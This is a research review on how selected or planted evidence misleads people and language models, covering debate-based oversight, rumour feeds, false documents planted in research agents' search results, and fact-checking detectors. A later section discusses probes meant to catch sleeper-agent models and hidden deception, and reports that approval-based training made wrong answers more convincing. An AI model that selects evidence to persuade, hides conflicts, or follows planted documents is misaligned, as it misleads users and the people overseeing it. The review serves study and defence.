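Stronger judges have generally gained more from hearing both sides. In Kenton's hidden-article tasks, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than with no help at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the advisers work through their disagreement together. It reports that, with one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed account than to choose between two skilled opponents.

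Recent models do not all become more accurate when they read both sides. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about science and technology, and neither the debaters nor the readers had a source to consult. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

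The same researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and chose topics on which about half would start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is real, but people who dropped their false beliefs and guessed at random would have reached 50%, so only about half of the 16-point gain required any sense of which side was right.

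Rahman's participants also had opinions about the topic, COVID-19. Those with mainstream views switched from a correct judgment to an incorrect one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with a debate. Among skeptics, the pattern of changes did not differ clearly between the two formats.

### How to test selected passages

These experiments suggest that a rival selector would help readers who can't open the source, but all the human ones let advisers write arguments around their quotations. A direct test would remove the arguments and keep the number of quotations fixed, so that a second selector doesn't simply mean more text. People would answer the same questions after reading one of the following:

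| What the reader sees | Who chooses it |
|---|---|
| Six exact quotations | One selector, assigned the right or the wrong answer |
| Six exact quotations | Two rival selectors, three each |
| Six exact quotations | A selector that sees the question but not the answers |
| The full source | – |

Comparing the first two rows would show how many wrong and right answers a rival prevents. Answer-blind selection did nearly as well as competition in the 2019 exams, so comparing the second and third rows would show whether competition is worth having.

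The sources should include some in which one sentence settles the question and others in which the answer depends on many sentences that are each weak evidence. The feature-debate model predicts that a rival will help much more with the first kind. QuALITY has too few of the second kind to test this. Michael's debaters could usually settle a question with a few short passages, even though the team had avoided questions that one or two sentences would answer.

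In another version of the experiment, a single selector would choose its own answer, as a search assistant does. Its readers might be more accurate overall than readers who see evidence for both sides, but still accept more wrong answers, so the researchers would have to report both figures.

Detecting small differences in accuracy requires large samples. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgments for each row of the table to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80%. Michael's comparison of human debate and consultancy used 250 judgments in total.

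## Do people and AI models notice that true evidence was selected?

Most readers of a search summary have no rival selector to show them what the summary left out, so they have to allow for missing evidence themselves. In theory, a reader who knows the selector's aim can do this well. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people do, and more recently they have tested language models in similar situations.

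### Predicting a jury from one side's arguments

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing because he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. His side argued that the store had allowed such visits for three years and now wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract let it limit these conversations to breaks and keep them off the shop floor.

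Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted as jurors. Others read the background alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 such jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions, and a reminder with every case, told these students that the jurors had read more than they had. The arguments added no facts to the background, so students could guess roughly what the missing side would argue, and their predictions should have been about the same whichever side they read.

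Students predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. The gap was larger in another experiment, where actors delivered each side's case on video for nearly four minutes. Students who watched the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, and those who watched the defendant's predicted 7.7.

Students with one side's arguments were also slightly too sure of themselves. Each student gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number of votes. The average range was 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate and sometimes less so. Over the six cases, the ranges narrowed for students who read one side and widened for those who read both. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people's confidence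 depends mainly on how well the information they have fits together, and one side's case fits together better than two opposing ones.

The bias was greatest when the two sides had about equally persuasive arguments, which is also when a selector can find good material for either answer.

Before making their predictions, half of the students in the last experiment rated whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering this question reduced the gap between the two sets of predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the unseen side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they didn't have a low opinion of its case. They apparently hadn't considered it before being asked.

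Telling students that they had only half the arguments therefore left a large error, while asking them to judge the missing half cut the error by more than half. A notice that a search summary quotes only selected passages would be more like telling students that arguments were missing than asking them to judge those arguments. However, the students were predicting other people's votes and might have reasoned differently if they had been deciding the cases themselves.

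### Silence and missing numbers

A reader who sees one side's arguments at least knows that another side exists, but it is harder to infer something from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so receivers should have treated silence as a bad sign, as the unravelling argument requires. But many receivers were not skeptical enough without repeated feedback, which users of a search assistant seldom get.

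The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average they expected correctly. In Grossman's apple example, suppose buyers work out that a silent seller has at most 25 apples but keep paying for 25. Sellers with fewer then have no reason to speak up, so silent sellers' boxes will hold 12.5 apples on average, and buyers will pay for twice what they get.

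Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) studied people who had to estimate a quantity when some signals were hidden for a predictable reason. A substantial share of them just averaged the signals they saw. Further tests suggested that many didn't think of the missing signals at all, and that this happened more often when the problem required more complicated calculations. This fits the jury experiments, where students' error shrank once a question drew attention to what was missing.

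### One true fact that suggests a wrong answer

Language models make a similar mistake. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran in English and Farsi. Each question comes with a true explanation of the right answer and a true hint that suggests a wrong one. One question is about which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, which leaves out his marriage to a Swiss student in 1914.

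The researchers gave nine models the questions with and without the hints. The hints lowered accuracy by 25% on average, and models chose the answer suggested by the hint up to 77% of the time. The researchers introduced each hint in the prompt as "a piece of information" and asked for only an option number, so the models had no chance to reason in writing or object.

A reader who knows nothing about Jamalzadeh could reasonably answer "Germany" after reading that hint. Other hints are easier to dismiss. For example, a question about who helped the University of Tehran set up its journalism institute comes with a fact about a medical program the university established with Johns Hopkins University. A model that answers "Johns Hopkins" has failed to check whether the fact answers the question, more than it has overlooked missing evidence. The benchmark includes both kinds of mistake, so the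 25% drop doesn't measure selection neglect alone. Shafiei and colleagues found that cases were hardest when the hint shared a person, institution or date with the correct explanation, as the Jamalzadeh hint does.

They also asked the models whether each hint and explanation was true. For the English hints, the models answered "true" 45.1% of the time and "uncertain" 42.3% of the time, so they often relied on hints that they did not call true. They called the explanations of the right answers true only 33.7% of the time. A filter that kept only the statements the models called true would have kept a larger share of the misleading hints than of the helpful explanations.

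### True posts that suggest a rumour

Readers sometimes reach a misleading conclusion by connecting several facts. To test this, Hu and colleagues built feeds of truthful posts about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. Language models composed a short feed from Twitter material for each of 1,090 rumours about these events, and no post stated the rumour as an established fact.

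Before seeing the rumour, each tested model read the feed and gave its account of what had happened. It then read the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. Each model did this five times per rumour.

One Charlie Hebdo rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim. The posts placed him at the scene early in the attack and later reported his death. A model inferred that he had died first, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In the Sydney feed, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

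Of the 14 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted fewer than 65% of the rumours. Three model families show how acceptance changed with newer or larger models:

| Models | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku: versions 3, 3.5 and 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1: nano, mini and full size | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5: 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |

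Newer Claude models and larger GPT-4.1 models resisted better, but larger Qwen2.5 models did worse. The steep improvement across the three Claude versions suggests this weakness may not be permanent. However, three small models from one company are weak evidence, and the newest model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025.

Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false and may have been true, so these percentages don't measure how often models believed something false. The mistake was to treat posts that only suggested a claim as establishing it. A model might also have learned about an event in training and credited the feed with something it already believed, which Hu and colleagues counted as acceptance too.

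The arrangement of the posts mattered a great deal. Models accepted the Charlie Hebdo rumours 77.0% of the time under the full procedure and 26.8% of the time under a simplified version with access to the same evidence. But the main test had no comparison feeds of randomly chosen posts, so it can't show how many rumours the models would have accepted if no one had been trying to suggest them.

The models were often confident as well as wrong. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs had the model report confidence of 80% or more in its own first account and then accept the rumour. When the researchers asked two of the models to reason step by step, the models' acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours rose by 3.1 and 6.8 points.

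Majority voting and a separate reviewer both helped little. When a rumour counted as accepted only if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it, the models still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. All five runs had read the same feed, so their agreement added no independent evidence. The researchers then gave the feed and all five reports, including their reasoning, to a separate DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. The same model had accepted 76.8% when tested alone, so a stronger reviewer might reject more.

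In a separate test, six open models accepted the rumour in about 60% of the misleading feeds, and they usually still accepted it after the most persuasive post was deleted. The researchers picked the post that had most raised each model's belief when shown alone. Deleting it reversed the model's verdict in 15.5% of all the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted a random post.

### Repetition, order and relevance

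In the fire example, a selector can show only as many kitchen sentences as the report contains. This limit no longer holds if readers count each repetition of a fact as new evidence. If the report had one kitchen sentence and a selector showed three rewordings of it, the odds should stay at 2 to 1 for the kitchen. A reader who treated the rewordings as separate findings would reach 8 to 1.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models make this mistake. Naphade introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with an average of nine web documents each. In one experiment, Naphade asked each model a question, then showed it up to ten documents that supported the opposite of its answer. The documents were either different from one another or rewordings of a single document. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

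| Model | Different documents | One document, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Repetition changed more answers than variety in all four models. With only 200 questions, some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the consistent direction is less likely to be. For Llama, different documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, and repetition changed more as the number grew. The documents carried no names or dates, so a model couldn't check whether two similar passages came from the same source. Agreement between independent sources does strengthen a case, and a reworded copy can look like a second independent source.

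Repetition had less effect when the models began with one document for each answer. They then needed more evidence before changing their answers, and Llama gave more weight to different documents than to repeated ones, although smaller models sometimes still favored repetition. This fits the finding from the debate experiments that readers benefit from seeing the other side's evidence, even when the two sides don't argue with each other.

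The order of the documents had a smaller effect. When two documents disagreed, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first. Larger models tended to change their beliefs less in response to documents, which would protect them from misleading selections but also make them slower to accept good evidence.

The models couldn't reliably identify which documents had swayed them. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one for 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% for a random guess. Asking models to reason step by step changed their average beliefs by less than half a percentage point.

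To test what makes one document more convincing than another, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a question and recorded which side they took. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, changes that tend to make people trust a text more, either didn't help or made the passage less convincing to the models. Adding a line that said the passage was about the question made it noticeably more convincing, although the line contained no evidence.

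The models in that study, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old. Wan and colleagues compared the models with earlier research on people instead of testing models and people on the same passages. Still, a preference for relevance would help a selector, because it can almost always find a true sentence on the right topic.

### Picking a side without saying so

When an AI assistant reads sources for a user and chooses between them, it makes a selection that the user can't see. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland became independent. The prompt told the model to describe any disagreement before answering. It mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In 22.4%, it described the conflict and declined to choose a side. In most of the others, it gave one document's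 answer as if it were undisputed.

The researchers could use the model's internal activity while it was answering to predict which document it would follow. Among pairs of answers that followed different documents, their measurement ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. They could also influence the choice by changing that activity. The model followed the second document 51.5% of the time without intervention, 74.7% when they pushed the activity in one direction, and 32.2% when they pushed it in the other. A different, weaker internal signal predicted whether the model would mention that the documents disagreed. Choosing a source and telling the user about the conflict therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

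The Qwen model has only 0.8 billion parameters, and a second model, with one billion, served as a partial check. Larger models may be better at reporting conflicts. When Naphade asked models directly whether documents disagreed, they detected conflicts at least 89.8% of the time. But detecting a conflict when asked about it is easier than mentioning it while answering another question, and most users don't ask about conflicts.

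### When the document itself is false

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested planted documents rather than selected ones by adding false documents to the search results of research agents working on 100 tasks. They tested two open agent frameworks, each with three language models, and counted only final reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own.

Without a planted document, none of the reports endorsed the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did. More documents made little difference, with the share at 61.0% after three and 58.3% after five. Google's Gemini Deep Research was harder to mislead with one document, at 27%, but reached 54% with three.

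Agents endorsed the false conclusion less often when they still had research to do after receiving the planted documents. They endorsed it in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived at the start, and in 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Prompting agents to treat what they found as unverified until they had corroborated it also lowered the rate. In one framework, the rate fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

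These rates can't be compared directly with the acceptance of rumours from truthful posts. Agents in Zhu and colleagues' test could look for the truth elsewhere and had to endorse a conclusion in a long report, while models in the rumour test saw only the posts and answered a direct question about one claim.

Misleading documents and selected true posts also call for different checks. Five models with web search had judged every planted document to be misleading before the researchers used it, so a system that examined each document separately could have caught them. The same check would pass a truthful post about a police officer's death. A reader has to ask whether the posts together establish that the officer died first, and what a fuller account would add.

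### Are people or models easier to mislead?

None of these studies gave people and models the same selected evidence, so the error rates can't show which group does better. But both groups often failed to apply a reason for doubt that they had access to. The students in the jury experiments expected the missing side to have a good case but didn't take that into account until someone asked about it. Models relied on hints that they wouldn't endorse, and research agents adopted conclusions from documents that the same underlying models could identify as misleading.

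Asking the students about the unseen side cut their bias by more than half, but it isn't clear whether the same question would help models. Asking models to reason step by step hardly changed their answers or made them worse. But a general request to reason doesn't direct attention to missing evidence, and none of these studies asked models how strong the unseen evidence was likely to be. More specific warnings seem to help. Hu and colleagues improved models' decisions with a monitor that warned the models when no single post established a claim.

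Students in the human studies also knew that they had read only one side, while nobody told the models reading truthful posts that the feed served a purpose. Some of the models' trust was therefore reasonable. But people who know that someone may be lying to them still make mistakes, as the judges in Michael's hidden-story experiment did.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same passages and tell them the same things about how someone chose them. The fire report could serve as a simple version. A reader who sees three kitchen sentences and ignores the selection should give the kitchen an 89% chance, while one who allows for it fully should say about 50%. The size of a reader's allowance would then be

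(89 − stated belief) ÷ (89 − 50),

with beliefs in percentage points. Someone who said 70% would have made about half the necessary allowance. Some readers should see a random draw instead and know that it is random. Their answer should stay at 89%, which would expose a reader who looks wary only because they say 50% to everything.

The researchers would also have to vary what readers know about the selection. They would tell some readers nothing, tell others that someone chose the sentences, and tell the rest that the person who chose them always argues for the kitchen. Comparing these groups would separate readers who don't suspect selection from those who suspect it but don't know how far to adjust. Half of each group could rate the unseen evidence first, which would test whether the question that helped the students helps models too.

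A model might recognize the fire report as a probability exercise and solve it, yet still trust three quotations in a news summary. The test should also include ordinary articles about events too recent to be in the models' training data, and ask questions that the researchers can answer from the full text. It would need many different models as well as many people, because running one model a hundred times shows only how much that model's answers vary.

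## Can misleading selection be detected or trained away?

If readers seldom allow for missing evidence on their own, software might catch misleading selections, or developers might train selectors to avoid them. The checks that take the least work use only a quotation and the claim beside it.

### Exact quotations that imply the claim

GopherCite's quotations must match the page. Menick and colleagues found that without this rule, the model quoted exactly only about 75% of the time. But the model still chose which passage to quote, and they point out that nothing in their method makes a quotation reflect the model's own reason for its answer.

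A second check, usually done by a language model, tests whether the quotation implies the claim, a relation that researchers call entailment. Suppose an inspector writes in a report, "A resident told me that the fire began in the kitchen", and notes two pages later that this resident was away that night. An assistant writes that, according to a resident, the fire began in the kitchen, and quotes the earlier sentence. The quotation is exact and implies the claim, so it passes both checks, neither of which covers the later page.

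*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives a political example. A politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the figure. The politician leaves out that most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work, and that the figure no longer counts many people who have given up looking for work. Standard fact-checking software compares the claim with the statistics and rates it true.

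### Comparing the selection with the whole source

A more direct test is to have the same judge answer the question twice, once from the selected passages and once from the whole source, and to flag the selection if the answers differ. The judge doesn't have to work out what is missing. In the fire example, the test flags a selection of three kitchen sentences. It passes a selection of two wiring sentences and one kitchen sentence, because that selection leads to the same answer as the full report.

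The test needs a judge that can read the whole source reliably, and people often use a selector because they don't have one. The weak judge that Perez and colleagues tested on long exam passages did better with the competing agents' selections than with the full text. If its two answers had differed, the one based on the full text would have been wrong more often. Current models can read far longer texts, so the test suits a contract or a court judgment. It can't be applied to an assistant that draws on the web, because there is no whole source to compare with.

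If a full reading is possible but takes a lot of work, a developer can do it for a random sample of answers. If 5% of a selector's answers are misleading, someone who carefully reads the sources behind 60 random answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one misleading answer. The developer can use the sample to estimate how often the selector misleads, but most answers remain unchecked.

A model can fail to notice what a selection leaves out even when it also sees the full source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using medical notes of the kind that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single error. Eight versions of a model judge read the transcript and scored both notes. The judges ranked the complete note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added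 or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues had found the same weakness in simpler material, including poems and number sequences. One suggested cause is that the mechanism models use to relate parts of a text cannot act on text that is absent. Doctors may not share the problem. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of each.

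Fox and colleagues couldn't get a usable detector by rewording the instructions or taking several votes. They got better results by making the judge list the facts in the transcript first, then check whether each one appeared in the note. A version that did this in a single prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, and named the missing fact. Both did badly when a note was missing the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere.

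Leaving out a fact is misleading only if the fact matters to the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a rule for claims that software has extracted from a longer text: missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. This works for one decisive omission, such as the resident's absence on the night of the fire, but it can fail when many small omissions add up. If a reader has seen three kitchen sentences, adding any one of the 14 wiring sentences lowers the odds for the kitchen from 8:1 to 4:1, which doesn't change the verdict. A checker that tested the wiring sentences one at a time would therefore label each one unimportant, even though adding four together would reverse the verdict.

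### Searching for evidence on the other side

When nobody can read the whole source, a checker can search it for evidence against the answer. The search should start from the rival answer, because a query about kitchen fires will mostly return passages about kitchens. Finding evidence against the answer doesn't prove that anyone cherry-picked. Someone who searched the fire report for evidence against the wiring would find six sentences, even though the wiring is the right answer. So the judge has to answer again with the new evidence included.

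An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Let *q* be the probability, before searching, that important counterevidence exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that counterevidence exists is

*q*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *qd*).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that counterevidence exists. If a search would find existing counterevidence 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. The statement "we found no evidence against this" therefore means little unless the reader knows how good the search was. A developer can estimate a search's detection rate by running it on questions where counterevidence is known to exist. Repeating a search in the same places adds almost no information, and no search can find evidence that nobody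 collected.

For news, detectors can use other outlets' coverage in place of the full source. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) gathers stories about the same event from outlets with different biases, identifies the important statements, and lists those that each story lacks. Two newer detectors also compare an article with related coverage. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) has a language model infer the intent behind an omission, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact so that later steps can use it. All three methods depend on someone having published the missing fact.

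Misleading selection can seldom be detected from the message alone. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw only a claim and its immediate context could often identify how readers would interpret it and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the claim misled, particularly when it did so by leaving information out.

### A verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence

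A checker that finds evidence on both sides needs a way to report it. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos provided one in *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset that *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes as 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last is for misleading claims that the evidence does not explicitly refute, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed.

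The label covers both true claims that leave something out, like Alice's, and claims on which sources disagree. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) defined it, for the human evaluation of submissions, as having both supporting and refuting evidence, which fits disagreement better than omission. Tang and colleagues object that such labels mostly capture conflict between sources rather than omission.

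Early systems almost never applied the verdict correctly. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports scores close to zero on this class and attributes them to a shortage of examples, since fewer than 7% of the training claims carried the label.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether newer models use the "conflicting" verdict when their instructions allow it. The models judged 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting", using evidence on both sides that human annotators had collected. The instructions described four situations that called for the "conflicting" verdict, told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Xu also tried a version that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, and one in which the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim. The table shows how often each judge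 still answered "supported" or "refuted".

| Judge | Detailed instructions | Brief instructions | Detailed, after listing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% |

Xu calls this error Cherry-pick Override. Detailed instructions clearly help. All four judges also wrongly called claims conflicting less often with them than with brief instructions, so the improvement didn't come from overusing that verdict. Listing both sides first had more mixed results. It stopped GPT-5.6 Terra from picking a side on 17 conflicting claims, but the model then wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting.

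At least two of the judges could detect the conflict. Xu asked each judge separately whether the evidence contained important support and important refutation, and required an exact quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed checks on whether this question worked for them. The judges also picked a side between about 9% and 29% of the time on 35 claims with too little evidence.

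Confidence scores don't solve this. In an earlier test, a panel of three older models had an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to pick one. Any threshold that removed most of the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts. Counting a claim as conflicting if even one model labeled it that way cut the errors from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

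All these rates assume that AVeriTeC's labels are right, which is uncertain. For example, the dataset labels the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia as conflicting. That evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Many careful readers would call the claim refuted, as the panel did. When two people reviewed 20 claims for Xu, one thought three should keep a conflicting verdict and the other thought two different ones should. The results show that models often depart from the dataset's verdict, but not how often a careful person would call that a mistake.

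A program can enforce a verdict of conflicting evidence when the judge doesn't choose it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge labels which way each passage points, and the program accepts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if no passages point in opposite directions. This stops the judge from ignoring a conflict it has identified, but the rule doesn't account for the weight of the evidence. It would label the fire report conflicting because six sentences favor the kitchen, although the report as a whole strongly favors the wiring. Xu found a similar problem with a program that decided verdicts from the state of the evidence alone. It cut accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 39%.

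Allowing a judge to answer "conflicting evidence" also cannot expose a selector that has already removed one side. A judge given only three kitchen sentences sees no conflict, so "supported" is a reasonable verdict on what it has read.

### Checking what a claim implies

For the politician's claim about unemployment, a checker has to compare the omitted facts with the message, because they don't contradict the statistic. Tang and colleagues built a system called TRACER to do this:

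1. It sorts evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out.
2. A language model infers the message that the claim is meant to convey, such as that the government's policies are working.
3. The model lists assumptions behind that message, and judges whether the message would become less likely if each one were false.
4. TRACER finds omitted evidence that bears on the important assumptions, and another prompt reconsiders the verdict.

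One test claim was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". HiSS, an existing fact-checking method, rated it true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim blamed Obama's policies, found evidence that rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

The researchers tested the system on 2,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Adding TRACER to HiSS raised the share of half-true claims it caught from 37.9% to 66.8%. The share of its half-true verdicts that were correct hardly changed, from 53.7% to 55.3%, so the extra detections didn't come from applying the label more carelessly. But almost half of those verdicts were still wrong. TRACER can also fail when a claim has no clear message or has several.

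A bigger limitation is that the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles. Professional fact-checkers had already found the missing facts, so TRACER only had to identify which ones mattered. This method is useful after a good search but can't substitute for it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that models need curated material like this even when they can reason and search the web.

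### Does any single post support the claim?

Hu and colleagues, whose truthful posts led models to accept rumors, first tested whether misleading feeds could be detected by how strongly each post moved a model's belief. The effects of individual posts varied more in misleading feeds than in ordinary reporting. But in artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact, feeds that properly supported their conclusions varied just as much. The researchers set an alarm threshold that only a tenth of feeds made from short, plain fragments exceeded, but 81% to 100% of the well-supported feeds also exceeded it. A post can strongly influence a model either because it is good evidence or because it invites a bad inference.

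They therefore built the Grounded Monitor, which checks support instead of influence. For a given claim, GPT-4.1-mini sorts posts into four groups: those that would establish the claim if the post is accurate, those that make it plausible without establishing it, those that undermine it, and those that are irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm when the feed as a whole strongly promotes the claim but no single post establishes it. If the claim is that an airport has closed, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers would set off the alarm, but an official closure notice would prevent it.

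The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. Hu and colleagues then passed the warning to four models and also let them answer "uncertain". The models' decision accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on feeds rewritten with fictional names.

A model that answered "uncertain" every time would have scored 66.4%, because 158 of the 238 test claims were rumors and both "false" and "uncertain" counted as correct answers to a rumor. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the fictional names and lower on the real ones. The monitor therefore made models that readily accepted rumors more cautious, but the scores don't show that it made them much better at telling rumors from true claims. The models also had no "uncertain" option before the monitor was added,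 so some of the gain may come from that option alone.

This caution can cause false alarms about true claims. Hu and colleagues also built feeds that promoted the 80 true claims, and in 61% of these feeds the monitor found no single post that established the claim. Those feeds promoted their claims about as strongly as the misleading feeds did, so the monitor probably flagged most of that 61%.

Many sound conclusions need several sources. Two altitude readings can together show that a plane fell quickly, although neither does alone. The monitor found direct support in 40.3% of feeds when a true claim stated a single fact, such as a number of deaths, and in 25.0% when the claim required an interpretation. In the fire report, no sentence settles the cause, so three sentences about the wiring would set off the alarm, and so would three about the kitchen. Hu and colleagues suggest an extended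 monitor that links each step of an argument to its source and checks the steps between them. For the plane, it would have to confirm that both readings came from the same aircraft and calculate the rate of descent.

The monitor can also miss cherry-picking. Suppose a selector shows a post quoting a witness who said they saw the fire start in the kitchen, but leaves out the witness's later retraction. The monitor would not flag this selection, because the post would establish the claim if accurate. The monitor is best at catching true fragments that only suggest a conclusion, so it has to work alongside a search for what the selector omitted.

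### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to check the selector instead of its output. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and is used to predict something about the model, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe built earlier to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears. The probe compares the model's activity after it is asked whether it is a helpful AI and the answer is "yes" with its activity when the answer is "no", then uses the difference to score other outputs. On a sleeper agent, the original method ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the model they had trained with RLHF, even the best of Wen and colleagues' improved versions did barely better than guessing.

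A deception detector won't catch misleading evidence selection if the selector isn't trying to deceive. A probe can learn to distinguish a sleeper agent's two modes, but a model rewarded for sounding right may behave the same way on every question and may not represent its wrong answers as wrong. In the exam experiments, the evidence agents also followed the same rule for right and wrong answers.

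Newer research on probes is more encouraging about deliberate deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and deception that models don't put into words. In some of its tests, models had known hidden goals, and another model that knew the goal labelled which answers were lies. Developers can't label answers this way when one-sided selection is a side effect of their own training rewards, because they have no known hidden goal to work from. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. A probe for evidence selection might test whether the model has read something that contradicts its answer. Assefa and Cho could predict from a small model's activity which of two conflicting documents it would follow, but nobody has shown that a probe can do the same for a research agent that has read 50 pages and quoted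 three.

### Rewarding correct answers

Training offers a way to prevent the problem. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right, then had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. The model gave more right answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had when the reward imitated human approval. This supports the pessimists' explanation that wrong answers become more convincing because training rewards approval.

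The explanations got no better, however, because nothing in the reward depended on them. On the reading questions they were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure". That is appropriate when the answer is wrong, but it also means judges don't accept correct answers. The problem didn't appear with computer programs, where judges could run the code. They became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The shortened passages that Chandna and colleagues found in the original experiment may also have affected the reading result, since a model can't explain its answer well without the relevant text.

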